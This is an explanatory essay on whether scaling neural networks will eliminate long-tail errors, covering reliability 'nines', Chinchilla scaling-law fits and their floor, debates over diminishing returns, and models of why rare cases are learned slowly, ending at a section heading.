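# Will scaling remove the long tail of AI errors? Evidence on diminishing returns and saturation

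## What the long tail and the asymptote mean

Chatbots, coding agents and driverless cars all run on neural networks, programs that learn their behaviour from examples. Developers have improved these systems largely by scaling, which means building bigger networks and training them on more data with more computation. Scaling has raised average performance, but the systems still fail on odd cases, such as a dog loose in stop-and-go traffic or a mortgage application with an ex-spouse on the title. Each kind of odd case is rare, but there are so many kinds that together they make up a substantial share of what a system encounters. Engineers call these cases the long tail. Experts disagree about whether further scaling will eliminate errors in the long tail, reduce them at ever greater cost, or leave some of them permanently.

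The case that scaling still works got stronger in November 2026. *Perplexity and Intelligence*, by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (2026), records how well the company's models predict text, going back to GPT-3.5 in 2022. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fits two straight lines to the figures. The penalty for bad predictions had fallen by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year since then, seven times as fast. Yet in the same month Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six models real tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met Epoch's standard for an employee, including the two models at the top of Epoch's capability index.

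This tends not to surprise people who build systems that must not fail. When NVIDIA (2026) announced Alpamayo, a family of models meant to reason through long-tail driving situations, Elon Musk replied that the hard part was "the long tail of the distribution", not getting to 99%, as Tesla North reported in *Elon Musk* (2026). Musk had a motive to play down the announcement, since his company Tesla sells a rival system, but the view is common well outside the car industry. Google engineers write in *Embracing Risk*, a chapter of the company's handbook on keeping online services running, that one increment of reliability may cost 100 times as much as the one before.

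### The basic terms

A parameter is an adjustable number inside a model. A straight line, y = ax + b, has two, and fitting the line to some points means finding good values for a and b. The largest language models have trillions of parameters. They are trained on text split into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. "I really like chocolate" is about four tokens. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used in training. A common rule of thumb is six operations per parameter per token, so a model with 1 billion parameters and 20 billion tokens of training text needs about 1.2 × 10²⁰ operations. Doubling both the parameters and the tokens quadruples the compute.

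A model's loss is its average penalty over all the tokens in a test text, and the penalty for each token is larger the less probability the model gave it. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, gives the example of a model that is shown "I really like" when the next word is "chocolate". The penalty is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gives to "chocolate", so a probability of 0.9 gives a penalty of 0.11, 0.5 gives 0.69, and 0.01 gives 4.6. *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (overfeed.news, 2026) lists the losses from OpenAI's post as about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, about 0.91 for GPT-4 and about 0.76 for a much later model. These losses correspond to typical probabilities of 37%, 40% and 47% for the right token.

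Those figures describe a model after pretraining, the long first stage when it learns to predict text. Kaplan points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, a later stage in which the model practises tasks and is rewarded for success. GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 came out almost three years apart with nearly the same loss, so Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Don't Worry About the Vase, 2026), credits most of OpenAI's progress in those years to the later stages. The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the sudden bend in 2026 is an artefact of measurement. Mowshowitz doubts it, but notes that the test text is small. OpenAI plotted loss against date, and Raschka would have liked to see it plotted against training compute. Without that plot, nobody outside the company can tell how much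 of the fall came from scale and how much from better methods.

Error rate is the share of tasks that a system gets wrong, so 30 failures in 1,000 tasks is 3%. Error rate and loss can rank models differently. Suppose one model gives the right token a probability of 0.99 in 99 cases out of 100 and 0.001 in the remaining case. Its loss is 0.079. A second model that gives the right token 0.92 every time has a slightly worse loss, 0.083, although it never gives the right token a low probability. Average loss can be low even when a model does very badly on a rare case, which is one reason why a falling loss curve does not settle whether scaling will remove the tail.

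Engineers count reliability in nines. A 90% success rate is one nine, 99% is two and 99.9% is three, so each additional nine divides the error rate by ten. In Google's example, a service that handles 2.5 million requests a day may fail 250 of them at four nines. At three nines it could fail 2,500.

The last term is the power law, a relation in which multiplying the input by a fixed factor multiplies the output by a fixed factor. Suppose ten times the compute always halves the error rate. A model that starts at 8% gets to 4% with 10 times the compute, 2% with 100 times and 1% with 1,000 times. The scaling exponent determines how fast the error rate falls. Here it is about 0.3, because 10 to the power 0.3 is roughly 2, and each new nine multiplies the compute needed by about 2,100. With an exponent of 0.1, each nine would multiply it by ten billion.

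### Novella's football field

Steven Novella, a neurologist who writes about science, argued in *Where's My Self-Driving Car?* (2021) that making self-driving cars safer gets geometrically harder as safety approaches 100%. He compared this to an American football field divided into ten segments, each twice as long as the one before. If the first segment is 10 yards long, the second is 20 and the tenth is 5,120.

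The field is now 10,230 yards long, and the stretch to the last marker takes just over half of the total effort. A team that has passed nine of the ten markers looks 90% finished from the stands, but it has covered 5,110 yards and still has 5,120 to go.

The final segment takes about half the total time because each segment takes twice as long as the last, a ratio Novella chose as an illustration and did not measure. If each segment took one and a half times as long as the last, the final one would take about a third of the total; if three times, two thirds. Novella's field also ends at 100%, while nines can be added without limit, and every nine after the first falls within the final segment, from 90% to 100%. Andrej Karpathy, who led Tesla's self-driving work for five years, described a "march of nines" to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in which every nine takes the same amount of work. Five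 nines would then take five times as much work as one. If every nine took 100 times as much work as the one before, five would take about 100 million times as much as one. The claim that "the last few percent are the hardest" is therefore compatible with very different amounts of work.

Resources can grow geometrically too, as Novella acknowledges. If the team's speed doubles whenever the segments double in length, each segment takes the same time, so progress looks steady from outside even though the effort is growing rapidly. Novella thought it was hard to extrapolate how the growth in difficulty and resources would balance out, but had little doubt that driverless cars would succeed, at least to some extent.

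### Three claims inside one word

An asymptote is a value that a curve approaches without reaching. The journalist Bob Sullivan, in *As AI enteres the real world*, uses the picture for AI. Finding the last 1% of the bugs in a program can take longer than finding the first 99%, some bugs never turn up, and progress resembles a curve that nears a limit and never gets there. But a bug that takes years to find is a different problem from a bug that nobody can find, and both differ from a bug that nobody is willing to pay to find. With made-up error rates the three look like this:

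| Compute, relative to the first model | 1 | 10 | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rising cost, limit of zero | 8% | 4% | 2% | 1% | 0.5% |
| Floor at 2% | 8% | 5% | 3.5% | 2.75% | 2.4% |
| Nobody pays past 2% | 8% | 4% | 2% | no larger model | no larger model |

If the error rate approaches zero as compute grows, enough compute can bring it down to any level above zero and eventually remove any particular error. But each halving takes ten times as much compute as the one before, so further reductions may become impractical.

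A floor is the level of error that remains however much a resource grows. In the second row, more compute shrinks only the error above 2%, so no amount of it can bring the total down to 1% unless something else changes too. The first two rows are hard to tell apart in real data because they start out much alike. On a test of 200 tasks, error rates of 4% and 5% mean eight and ten failures, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The rows separate clearly only once a system is close to the floor. A score can also flatten because of limits in the test itself. If 2% of the answer key is wrong, a perfect system will appear to stall at 98%. Saturation means that a score has stopped rising, whether because of the system or the test.

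The third row is an economic decision. Suppose that the first three models cost $1 million, $10 million and $100 million, and that each percentage point of error costs customers $50 million. Going from 4% to 2% costs another $90 million and saves customers $100 million. Going from 2% to 1% would cost another $900 million and save them $50 million, so the developer stops at 2%. Google makes the same calculation for a service with $1 million in revenue. Raising availability from 99.9% to 99.99% is worth $900, so the company should not do it if it costs more than that. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2, one of the strongest models on sale, is already too expensive to be worth using for many tasks.

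The stopping point depends on how much harm an error does. Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), requires employers to reduce risk until further reductions would cost grossly more than they are worth. In HSE's *ALARP "at a glance"*, spending £1 million to spare five workers bruised knees is obviously disproportionate, while spending the same sum to prevent an explosion that could kill 150 people is obviously proportionate. HSE acknowledges that this standard does not mean zero risk, and it expects employers to look again as better methods appear. The stopping point for AI would likewise move if the price of compute fell far enough, but a true floor would not.

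### Why the last errors can hold most of the value

John Wentworth, who writes about AI alignment, argues in *Value of the Long Tail* that a system that is right 99% of the time can deliver much less than 99% of the benefit. His main example, which returns in the sequel, *What's Hard About Long Tails?*, is a self-driving car that needs a human to prevent an accident on one trip in a hundred. Someone must still sit behind the wheel on every trip, because nobody knows in advance which one will need them. Most of the value of a self-driving car comes from freeing that person, so Wentworth guesses that the 99% car captures less than a tenth of that value, perhaps less than a hundredth.

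Wentworth had run into this problem at a mortgage startup. About 90% of the approval conditions were fairly easy to automate, but most loans had something odd about them. For example, if an application has ten independent conditions and each is odd one time in ten, only 35% of applications can be processed without a person.

A company can work around the long tail of errors in two ways. It can simplify the environment, as factories do, so that unusual cases stop arising. Or it can have one person supervise many machines and step in when needed, like the attendant at self-checkout tills. Supervision fails when there is no time to call for help, as in a car about to crash, or when the helper would need to understand the whole case before dealing with any part of it, as with a complicated mortgage. Where neither problem applies, a system that makes many errors can still be very valuable.

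In the sequel, Wentworth makes the stronger claim that fixing problems as they come up cannot clear a long tail. With 100 subsystems and failures that arise from any six interacting, Wentworth counts 100⁶, or a trillion, possible sources of failure. Counting each set of six only once gives about 1.2 billion, still too many to patch by hand. A commenter objected that having many possible failures does not make them likely, and that real driving errors look more like mistaking a woman holding a bicycle for a woman riding one. This seems right as far as it goes, because the count matters only if the rare combinations together affect a meaningful share of trips, and Wentworth assumes that they do.

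Another commenter suggested that most of a product's value comes only after its reliability passes a threshold. At a failure rate of 0.1% a product might win 1% of its potential market, at 0.01% half of it, and at 0.001% nearly all. These numbers are invented, but they show the opposite pattern from Google's calculation, in which the fifth nine is worth $90, a tenth as much as the fourth. Here the fourth and fifth nines are each worth about 49 times as much as the first three combined. A developer who judged each nine by its immediate return would stop just before the large gains.

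### The main positions

Few people deny that each further gain from scaling takes more resources. Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* argues that returns are poor because the exponents are so small, and that the famous scaling graphs, which show loss falling steadily as resources grow, hide this. Gwern argues in *Scaling 'Diminishing Returns'* that this was always true, and that the phrase "diminishing returns" should be reserved for results worse than the known power laws predict. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, has cautioned that scaling laws "are not physical laws" but regularities that have held so far, in remarks that Fortune (2025) reprinted.

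More sceptical writers argued that the gains themselves were ending. In *CONFIRMED*, Gary Marcus said in late 2024 that scaling was running out. In *What if AI Doesn't Get Much Better Than This?*, Cal Newport argued in 2025 that bigger models had begun to disappoint and that companies had turned to later stages of training instead. The flat stretch in OpenAI's loss figures fits part of this account, but the steep fall in 2026 does not. Epoch AI's capability index does not fit it either. The best score has risen 14 points a year since September 2024, when the first models trained to reason at length appeared, compared with 6 points a year for models without that training.

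Others accept that models are becoming more capable but doubt that reliability, meaning dependable success across repeated runs and varied conditions, keeps pace. Arachne's *AI's Reliability Gap* calculates that a model that succeeds 80% of the time will almost certainly succeed at least once in four tries, but has only a 41% chance of succeeding in all four. Kevin Kelly, at The Technium, thinks that each additional nine of reliability, such as going from 99% to 99.9%, needs a new way of working and never comes from more of the same. Others hope that general models will handle situations they have never encountered, so that nobody has to fix the long tail case by case. Patel put a version of this to Karpathy, suggesting that today's models get much of the common sense that driverless cars took years to acquire without separate work on it. Karpathy was not sure how much they get this way.

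## What scaling laws predict about the remaining error

Arguments about how far scaling can go usually start from one equation, known as a scaling law. It gives a language model's loss, L, from its number of parameters, N, and the number of tokens in its training text, D:

L(N, D) = E + A/Nᵃ + B/Dᵇ

E is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and data. A/Nᵃ is the extra loss from the model being too small, and B/Dᵇ is the extra loss from too little training text. Together they make up the reducible loss, and both shrink towards zero as N and D grow. The exponents a and b set how fast they shrink, while A and B set their starting size. Researchers find the five constants by training many models of different sizes and picking the values that best reproduce those models' losses.

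### How the formula acquired a floor

*Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan et al., 2020), the first widely used version, fitted plain power laws to the loss, without the constant term E. The exponents were 0.076 for parameters, 0.095 for data and 0.050 for compute, and some of the trends held while the resource grew more than ten-million-fold. Kaplan's team knew the curves would have to flatten before reaching zero, because nobody can predict text perfectly, but they saw no flattening yet.

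Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind added the floor in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022). They studied how to divide a fixed amount of compute between a bigger model and more text, and concluded that the two should grow together, at roughly 20 tokens per parameter. To test this, they trained Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. It beat a DeepMind model four times its size that was trained with about the same compute. People now call the formula the Chinchilla law.

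DeepMind's published scaling-law constants were inaccurate. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) recovered the data from the plots in DeepMind's paper and repeated the fit for Epoch AI. The published constants fitted the data badly, and their error bars were so narrow that they would have required more than 600,000 experiments, when DeepMind had probably run fewer than 500. DeepMind's fitting program had stopped too early, and its paper rounded the constants too coarsely. The corrected values agree with the results of DeepMind's other two methods.

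| Fit | E | A | a (parameters) | B | b (data) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | none | – | 0.076 | – | 0.095 |
| 2022 | 1.69 | 406 | 0.34 | 411 | 0.28 |
| 2024 | 1.817 | 482 | 0.348 | 2,085 | 0.366 |

Another concern was how DeepMind had counted parameters. Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*, found three possible readings of the counts. These differ by up to 15.2%, but the choice between them barely affects the results.

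With the 2024 constants, the formula gives Chinchilla a loss of 1.974. The floor, which scaling can't reduce, accounts for 1.817 of this. Limited model size adds 0.082 and limited training data adds 0.075. Unlimited scaling would therefore lower Chinchilla's loss by 8%. That improvement could be trivial or enormous, depending on what a model has to learn to achieve it.

### One curve, two exponents

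The data exponent tripled between the 2020 and 2022 fits, which greatly reduces the amount of text needed for a given improvement. To cut the reducible loss from limited data by a factor of 100, a developer has to increase the training text by a factor of 100 to the power 1/b, where b is the data exponent. That means 10²⁰ times as much text with an exponent of 0.1, about 10⁷ times as much with 0.28, and about 300,000 times as much with Epoch AI's 0.366.

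An exponent fitted without a floor comes out smaller because it describes the whole loss, including the part that never goes away. The difference between the two papers' exponents therefore doesn't mean that text became easier to learn. The table below uses the 2024 constants for a model of unlimited size. The reducible loss falls by a factor of 2.3 from each row to the next, but an exponent calculated without the floor would get smaller with each step.

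| Training tokens | Reducible loss | Total loss | Exponent if one ignores the floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 1.064 | 2.881 | – |
| 10 billion | 0.458 | 2.276 | 0.10 |
| 100 billion | 0.197 | 2.015 | 0.05 |
| 1 trillion | 0.085 | 1.902 | 0.02 |
| 10 trillion | 0.037 | 1.854 | 0.01 |

Exponents below 0.1 describe the total loss, while exponents around 0.3 describe the reducible loss, which is the part above the floor. Taking 0.1 from a fit without a floor and applying it to the error above the floor mixes the two conventions. In the hundredfold example, this mistake overstates the data needed by a factor of about ten trillion.

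### The pessimistic case

Computational scientists Peter Coveney and Sauro Succi argued in *The wall confronting large language models* (2025) that scaling cannot make language models reliable enough for scientific work at any reasonable cost. They and Alex Hansen restated the core of the argument in *On the Smallness of the Large Language Models Scaling Exponents* (2026).

Succi and colleagues treat loss as an error, like the gap between a simulation and the exact solution of an equation. Halving the error of a typical grid simulation takes about 1.4 times the resources. Monte Carlo methods, which use random sampling and are known for converging slowly, need four times. Language models have scaling exponents of 0.05 to 0.10, and at 0.1, halving the loss takes 2¹⁰, or 1,024, times the resources. Energy use cannot keep growing at that rate, so they conclude that the field should turn to other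 methods, such as models that build in knowledge of physics. They don't say that progress has stopped, and they accept that language models have not hit a "wall", which they define as a point where more data makes the loss worse.

In his Forethought essay *The Scaling Paradox*, Toby Ord finds it paradoxical that scaling laws with such poor returns inspired such remarkable systems. He told 80,000 Hours that halving the remaining error takes a million times as much compute. Developers have already made one such increase. A second halving would require another millionfold increase, and Ord said "probably it's game over" by the third.

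Ord's figure of a million follows from a compute exponent of 0.05, because halving the loss then takes 2²⁰, or about a million, times the compute. That exponent comes from the 2020 fit, which did not include an irreducible loss. The 2024 fit implies a much smaller increase for halving the reducible loss. If a developer divides compute optimally between model size and data, the compute exponent is ab/(a + b), or about 0.18. Halving the reducible loss then takes about 49 times the compute, and halving it three times takes about 116,000 times. These are still large increases, but developers have managed increases of that size before.

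Succi and colleagues answer this objection by taking a curve with an underlying exponent of one third and adding a floor equal to 1% of the starting loss. Once the data has grown about a million-fold, the floor exceeds the reducible part of the loss, and the exponent for the total loss falls towards zero. With a floor of 10%, this happens after 729-fold growth. Today's models are far past both points, so in their view the small exponents matter in practice.

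The pessimists' arithmetic is right, but their conclusion follows only if the floor, E, is error that a better system could remove. A perfect forecaster of fair coin tosses always has a loss of 0.69, and its exponent is zero because there is nothing left to learn. A lot of text is unpredictable in the same way. For example, no reader can know what name a novelist will give the next character. If E is mostly this kind of unpredictability, an exponent near zero means the model has learned almost everything it can. The pessimists' case is stronger if E also includes things that a better system could learn, but the fit gives only one number for E and cannot separate the two.

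### What the last bit of loss might hold

A small change in loss can accompany a large change in the error rate. Interconnects' *How scaling changes model behavior* compares writing a long answer to making a computer chip, which takes hundreds or thousands of sequential steps. If each of 1,000 steps succeeds 99.9% of the time, the whole process succeeds 36.8% of the time, but if each succeeds 99.99% of the time, that rises to about 90%. A slight improvement in predicting each token could therefore take a task from nearly impossible to nearly solved.

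The calculation assumes that failures occur independently and at random. A commenter on the essay pointed out that a 1% failure rate could instead come from scattered steps that are hard for different reasons, or from one missing ability that causes repeated failures. More training, or several attempts at each answer, should help with random failures. Larger models should help with scattered hard steps. A little targeted training might fix a missing ability, or the problem might persist through any amount of scaling. Average loss does not distinguish these cases, though they have very different implications for the long tail.

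*The Scaling Hypothesis* (2020), by the pseudonymous writer Gwern, argues more boldly that the last reductions in loss require the most understanding. A model first learns the patterns that help most often, such as spelling, common phrases and grammar. The remaining errors involve things like keeping track of who knows what or working out what caused an event. These take a good deal of understanding to get right, but they affect few tokens, so they barely change the average loss.

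For example, suppose a detective story of 100,000 tokens names the killer once, in its last line. A model that uses the clues might give the right name a probability of 90%, where a weaker model gives it 5%. This lowers the average loss over the book by about 0.00003, which is too small to notice on a scaling graph even though only the stronger model identifies the killer.

If Gwern is right, the number of times loss has halved is a poor measure of progress, and OpenAI's record supports this. Its models' loss has fallen by less than a quarter since GPT-3.5, while their abilities have grown from fluent conversation to solving open problems in mathematics. All of OpenAI's losses are below Epoch AI's floor of 1.817 because, as Cotra and Denain note, OpenAI tests its models on its own code, and code is more predictable than ordinary prose. The floor depends on the kind of text and how it is split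 into tokens. 杨 (2026) reports in *OpenAI 公开大模型 “困惑度” 内部数据，呼吁以该指标建立 AI 行业安全发展红线* that Pachocki concedes nobody knows the floor for OpenAI's test text, but thinks that small drops near it bring large gains in intelligence.

This argument is uncomfortable for optimists because, if the abilities that matter most affect only the last sliver of loss, detecting them may take a gigantic test text and learning them may take a similarly gigantic amount of training. It is also unclear which abilities to expect at a given loss. Don't Worry About the Vase quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing writer on AI risk, as saying that no one had predicted which capabilities would appear at which loss.

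### Better methods move the curve

A scaling law describes what happens when resources grow and methods stay the same, but methods improve too. If a new training technique makes every token as useful as two were before, the effect is the same as doubling D, so the data term in the 2024 formula falls by 22% without any new text.

Improvements like this seem to account for much of the recent progress. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said most of the Claude models released in 2026 used fewer than 10²⁶ operations each, including models that advanced the state of the art. A model with a trillion parameters would reach that figure after about 17 trillion tokens. McCandlish added that many used far fewer, and that people tend to overestimate Anthropic's training compute.

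A new method that lowers A or B cuts the reducible loss by the same percentage at every scale, while one that raises an exponent helps more as models grow. *Coupled Scaling* (Wang, 2026) cites evidence of both. In one comparison, a language model that runs its middle layers twice had a steeper scaling curve than a closely matched model that runs them once, although the two also differed in other ways. Other studies find that changes to the training procedure don't affect the exponents.

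This is a good reply to anyone who expects AI progress to stall because the exponents are small, but a weaker one to Coveney and Succi, who object to relying on scale and want new methods themselves.

### What loss leaves out

The late-2026 debate over Pachocki's proposal produced the best public evidence on how far loss and ability can diverge. Pachocki wants AI developers to agree on common limits based partly on perplexity, and not to cross each one until they can monitor and understand AI behaviour well enough. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss. At a loss of 0.76, perplexity is 2.1, so the model is on average about as unsure as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens.

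Kaplan calls loss an excellent research tool, useful for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining, but sees problems with using it as a limit. The main one is that it misses reinforcement learning. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) gives Kaplan's figures for four OpenAI models, with their scores on a capability index that Anthropic uses internally:

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
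|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

The first three have almost the same loss, but their scores differ by 22 points. GPT-4.5 has the lowest loss of the four but scores 12 points below o3, so a limit on loss would have stopped the less capable model first. Similarly, Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly equal losses but scored 130, 133 and 140.

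Kaplan also warns that developers could easily get around a limit. 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026) explains that a change to the training setup can worsen the loss figure without making the model weaker. Even without such manipulation, loss figures can mislead when the measurement changes. OpenAI changed how it splits text into tokens with GPT-4o, and some readers worry that its graph does not correct for this. Longer tokens are harder to predict, so an equally good model can have a higher loss per token.

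Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, tried to measure how much progress does not show up in loss. The paper looked at reasoning models whose parameters are free to download. When perplexity stayed the same, their scores on Epoch AI's capability index rose 52% as fast as the best such models improved overall (95% confidence interval 35% to 75%). The result changed little whether the test text was code, web pages or a mixture. Ivanov is unsure whether it carries over to the leading companies' closed models.

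Roughly half of the improvement in these models would have happened even if loss had not fallen, so a scaling law is a poor guide to when AI will stop getting better. The improvement doesn't show that the long tail is shrinking, because a capability index combines benchmark scores, and a model can gain many points on it while still failing on the same rare cases.

### Telling a floor from a slow stretch

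OpenAI's losses fell steeply in 2026, after a slow stretch that someone at the end of 2025 might have mistaken for the approach to a floor a little below 0.9.

In *Coupled Scaling*, Wang treats a task as a collection of independent patterns, each responsible for part of the error. Some are patterns that a given kind of model can't represent, and these, together with any randomness in the task, set the floor below which its error can't fall. The model could learn the other patterns but hasn't yet, and more resources will eventually remove the error they cause.

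Suppose four patterns account for 50%, 30%, 15% and 5% of the error on a task. Two systems each learn one pattern per increase in budget, starting with the largest, so both errors fall to 50%, then 20%, then 5% of the initial level. The first system cannot represent the fourth pattern, so its error stays at 5%, while the second learns it and reaches zero. Because their first three results are identical, no curve fitted to those results can distinguish the two systems.

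Real systems may skip an important pattern and learn many less important ones first. In Wang's model, this changes how fast error falls but not its floor. Wang simulated learners for which the number of patterns mastered without a gap, counting from the most important, grew at the same rate. Depending on which other patterns they learned, their error fell with an exponent from 0.15 to 0.40. A tenfold cut in error takes about 4.6 million times the budget at 0.15 and about 316 times at 0.40. Over any range of budgets a laboratory can afford, the slower learner could easily be mistaken for one that had reached its floor.

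The usual test for a floor is to fit the curve with and without one and see which version better predicts the loss of models larger than those in the fit. This is useful, but a pattern that models learn late can bend the curve just as a floor would. A better check is to increase a different resource. In the 2024 formula, if a developer keeps enlarging a model but holds its training text at 100 billion tokens, the loss levels off at 2.01. Adding text lowers the loss further, because the apparent floor came only from a shortage of data.

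Researchers can also change the training method while keeping the same architecture. If an error that looked permanent then disappears, the network was able to represent the missing pattern. This does not prove that scaling alone would have removed the error, because, as Wang notes, training can change what a network is able to represent.

Wang proposes looking inside the network. Researchers would measure which patterns it has learned, predict its loss from those measurements alone, and check the prediction against results they had set aside. They would start with small systems in which they can observe the patterns directly, and move on to larger networks if that worked. A pattern that was slowly forming would point to a slow stretch, even if the loss had not yet moved, while one that stayed absent at every size would be evidence of a floor.

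## Why rare cases are learned slowly

A fitted scaling law describes how slowly loss falls but doesn't explain why. One explanation is that most kinds of cases are rare, and a system can handle a kind only after it has appeared in training. Most of the training data then repeats kinds the system can already handle. These conditions are enough to produce a power law, with an exponent that depends on how heavy the tail of rare cases is.

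### Counting the cases a learner has seen

Hutter (2021) worked this out in *Learning Curve Theory* for about the simplest possible learner. It keeps a table of every case it has seen, each with its right answer. It gets a case right if the case is in the table and wrong otherwise.

If a case makes up a share p of everything the learner encounters, the chance that it never appears in T training examples is (1 − p)ᵀ. For a case that occurs one time in 1,000, this chance is 37% after 1,000 examples and 0.7% after 5,000. A case causes an error only if it was missing from training and then occurs, so the error rate is the sum of p(1 − p)ᵀ over all cases.

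With 1,000 equally common cases, the error rate would also be 37% after 1,000 examples and 0.7% after 5,000. This decline is exponential, since every further 1,000 examples remove 63% of the remaining error. A long tail makes the decline much slower.

If we rank the cases from most common to rarest, we can model their frequency as proportional to 1/rankᵇ. (This b is unrelated to the data exponent in the scaling law.) With b = 2, the tenth most common case is 100 times rarer than the most common one. A smaller b means a heavier tail, with rare cases making up a larger share of the total.

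After T examples, the learner has probably seen the cases with a frequency above 1/T and missed most of the others. Because a case's frequency is proportional to 1/rank^b, the cutoff lies at a rank proportional to T^(1/b). The cases beyond a given rank together make up a share proportional to 1/rank^(b − 1), so the error rate falls as 1/T^((b − 1)/b).

With b = 2, the exponent is 0.5. Four times the data doubles the number of cases in the table, which halves the share still missing. With b = 1.25, the exponent is only 0.2, and halving the error takes 32 times the data. The learner needs 16 times as many cases in its table, and the rarest of them are 32 times rarer than the rarest it had before.

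In this model, each further reduction in error takes more data, but the error never levels off. If the list of cases is finite, the error eventually falls faster than a power law. Hutter tested the model on a text of 20,469 words, in which more than half of the distinct words appeared only once. A power law fitted the learning curve reasonably well at first, but the error later fell faster because the text had a finite number of words.

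*Learning curves in natural and artificial systems* (Novikov, 2026) reports that researchers had independently derived the same exponent outside AI, for debugging, assembly and repair work. Novikov's version also allows for forgetting, which does create a floor for the error rate. Suppose a system learns an unfamiliar case 90% of the times it meets one, and forgets a familiar case 10% of the times it meets one. The error rate then levels off at 10%, however long the training lasts.

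### When common cases drown out rare ones

The counting learner needs to see a case only once. Neural networks usually need to see it more than once, because they use the same parameters for every case, and training on one case disturbs what they have learned about others. In *Why Learning from Data Gets Harder in the Tail*, Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2026) calculated how much this could slow learning. They work at Mobileye, which develops driver-assistance and self-driving systems.

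A driver can sometimes safely either change lanes or stay put. A recording shows only what the driver did, so a network trained on recordings gets different answers for the same situation. In a mathematical model of this problem, 90% of the training examples are of one common type with two equally likely answers. The other 10% are spread over many rare cases, each with one fixed answer.

The network trains by stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which adjusts the parameters a little after each example. Every time a particular rare case appears, SGD pushes the network in the same direction, towards the right answer. If the case appears with probability p at each step, these pushes add up to a signal of about pT after T steps.

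The common examples also change the network's weights, even after it has correctly learned that both answers are equally likely, because each example shows only one of them. These changes go in random directions and partly cancel, so after T steps their sum has size about √T. If the inputs have d dimensions, only about 1/√d of this sum lies along the direction that matters for the rare case, so the noise in that direction is about √(T/d).

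The network learns a rare case only once the signal exceeds the noise, which takes about 1/(dp²) steps. Suppose a case appears once in 100,000 examples and d = 1,000. After a million steps the signal is 10 and the noise is 32, so the network has learned nothing reliable about the case. Both reach 100 after 10 million steps. The counting learner would have needed about 100,000 examples.

Because p is squared, a case that is ten times rarer takes 100 times as many steps. The error rate falls as 1/T to the power (b − 1)/(2b), half the exponent of the counting model, and every factor in the data requirement is squared:

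| b | Data to halve the error, counting | Data to halve the error, with noise | Data for another nine, counting | Data for another nine, with noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 times | 16 times | 100 times | 10,000 times |
| 1.5 | 8 times | 64 times | 1,000 times | 1 million times |
| 1.25 | 32 times | 1,024 times | 100,000 times | 10 billion times |

If b is close to 1.25, collecting more driving data is an impractical way to add nines of reliability. Mobileye has a commercial interest in this conclusion. Its article warns against relying on more and more data to train a single network to drive, and ends by referring readers to the company's own tool for avoiding the problem.

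The argument for such a small b is weak. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua say that the Chinchilla law has an exponent below 0.1, which their model would give at b = 1.25. But exponents that small come from the 2020 fit, while Chinchilla's data exponent is between 0.28 and 0.37. Matching this range would require a b between 2.3 and 3.7 in the noise model, or between 1.4 and 1.6 in the counting model. We cannot tell from the exponent alone which model is right. Novikov points out that, in general, quite different mechanisms produce learning curves of the same shape.

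The noise model also describes a very simple network, with one hidden layer and plain SGD. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua conjecture that deeper networks would do even worse. Hutter's results suggest that the extra slowness in Mobileye's model comes from how SGD updates shared parameters, not from a lack of information in the data. When Hutter added random errors to the answers, a learner that stored each case separately kept the exponent (b − 1)/b. A better training method might therefore avoid the extra slowness, although Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua describe it as an information-theoretic limit.

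### Better training methods for the tail

Developers of large language models have long preferred other training methods to plain SGD, usually Adam, which adjusts the step size for each parameter separately. A newer method, Muon, evens out the updates so that common patterns do not dominate rare ones.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Muon Outperforms Adam in Tail-End Associative Memory Learning*, tested three training methods, SGD, Adam and Muon, on rare facts. They invented biographies for more than 200,000 people, made some people appear far more often than others according to a power law, and trained a 160-million-parameter network to answer questions about them. With every method, the network learned the details of common people almost perfectly. For rare people, SGD did poorly, Adam did better and Muon did much better.

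*Muon in Associative Memory Learning* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) also gives a theoretical reason to think the gain could be large. It analyses a simple memory network with noisy answers and power-law frequencies. With ordinary gradient descent, the avoidable loss falls no faster than 1/T to the power (b − 1)/b, the same exponent as in the counting model. With Muon, it falls roughly as 1/T². At b = 2, halving the loss takes four times as many steps with gradient descent, but about 1.4 times as many with Muon.

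In that analysis, however, every step uses the true frequencies of all the cases, including the rarest. The result shows how fast a network can learn what is in its data, but no training method can teach it an arbitrary fact that the data leave out.

It is also unclear how much of the advantage remains in large models. *On the Optimizer Dependence of Neural Scaling Laws* (Ramani and Jain, 2026) reports that a method related to Muon raised the exponent for model size from 0.12 to 0.31 in a simplified network. But it also cites an experiment on real language models in which the speed-up from Muon and a similar method shrank from about 1.4 times in small models to 1.1 times at 1.2 billion parameters. Mobileye's squared penalty is therefore probably too pessimistic for networks trained with modern methods. The counting model's simpler problem remains, because a rare case may not be in the data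 at all.

### Earlier accounts of the tail
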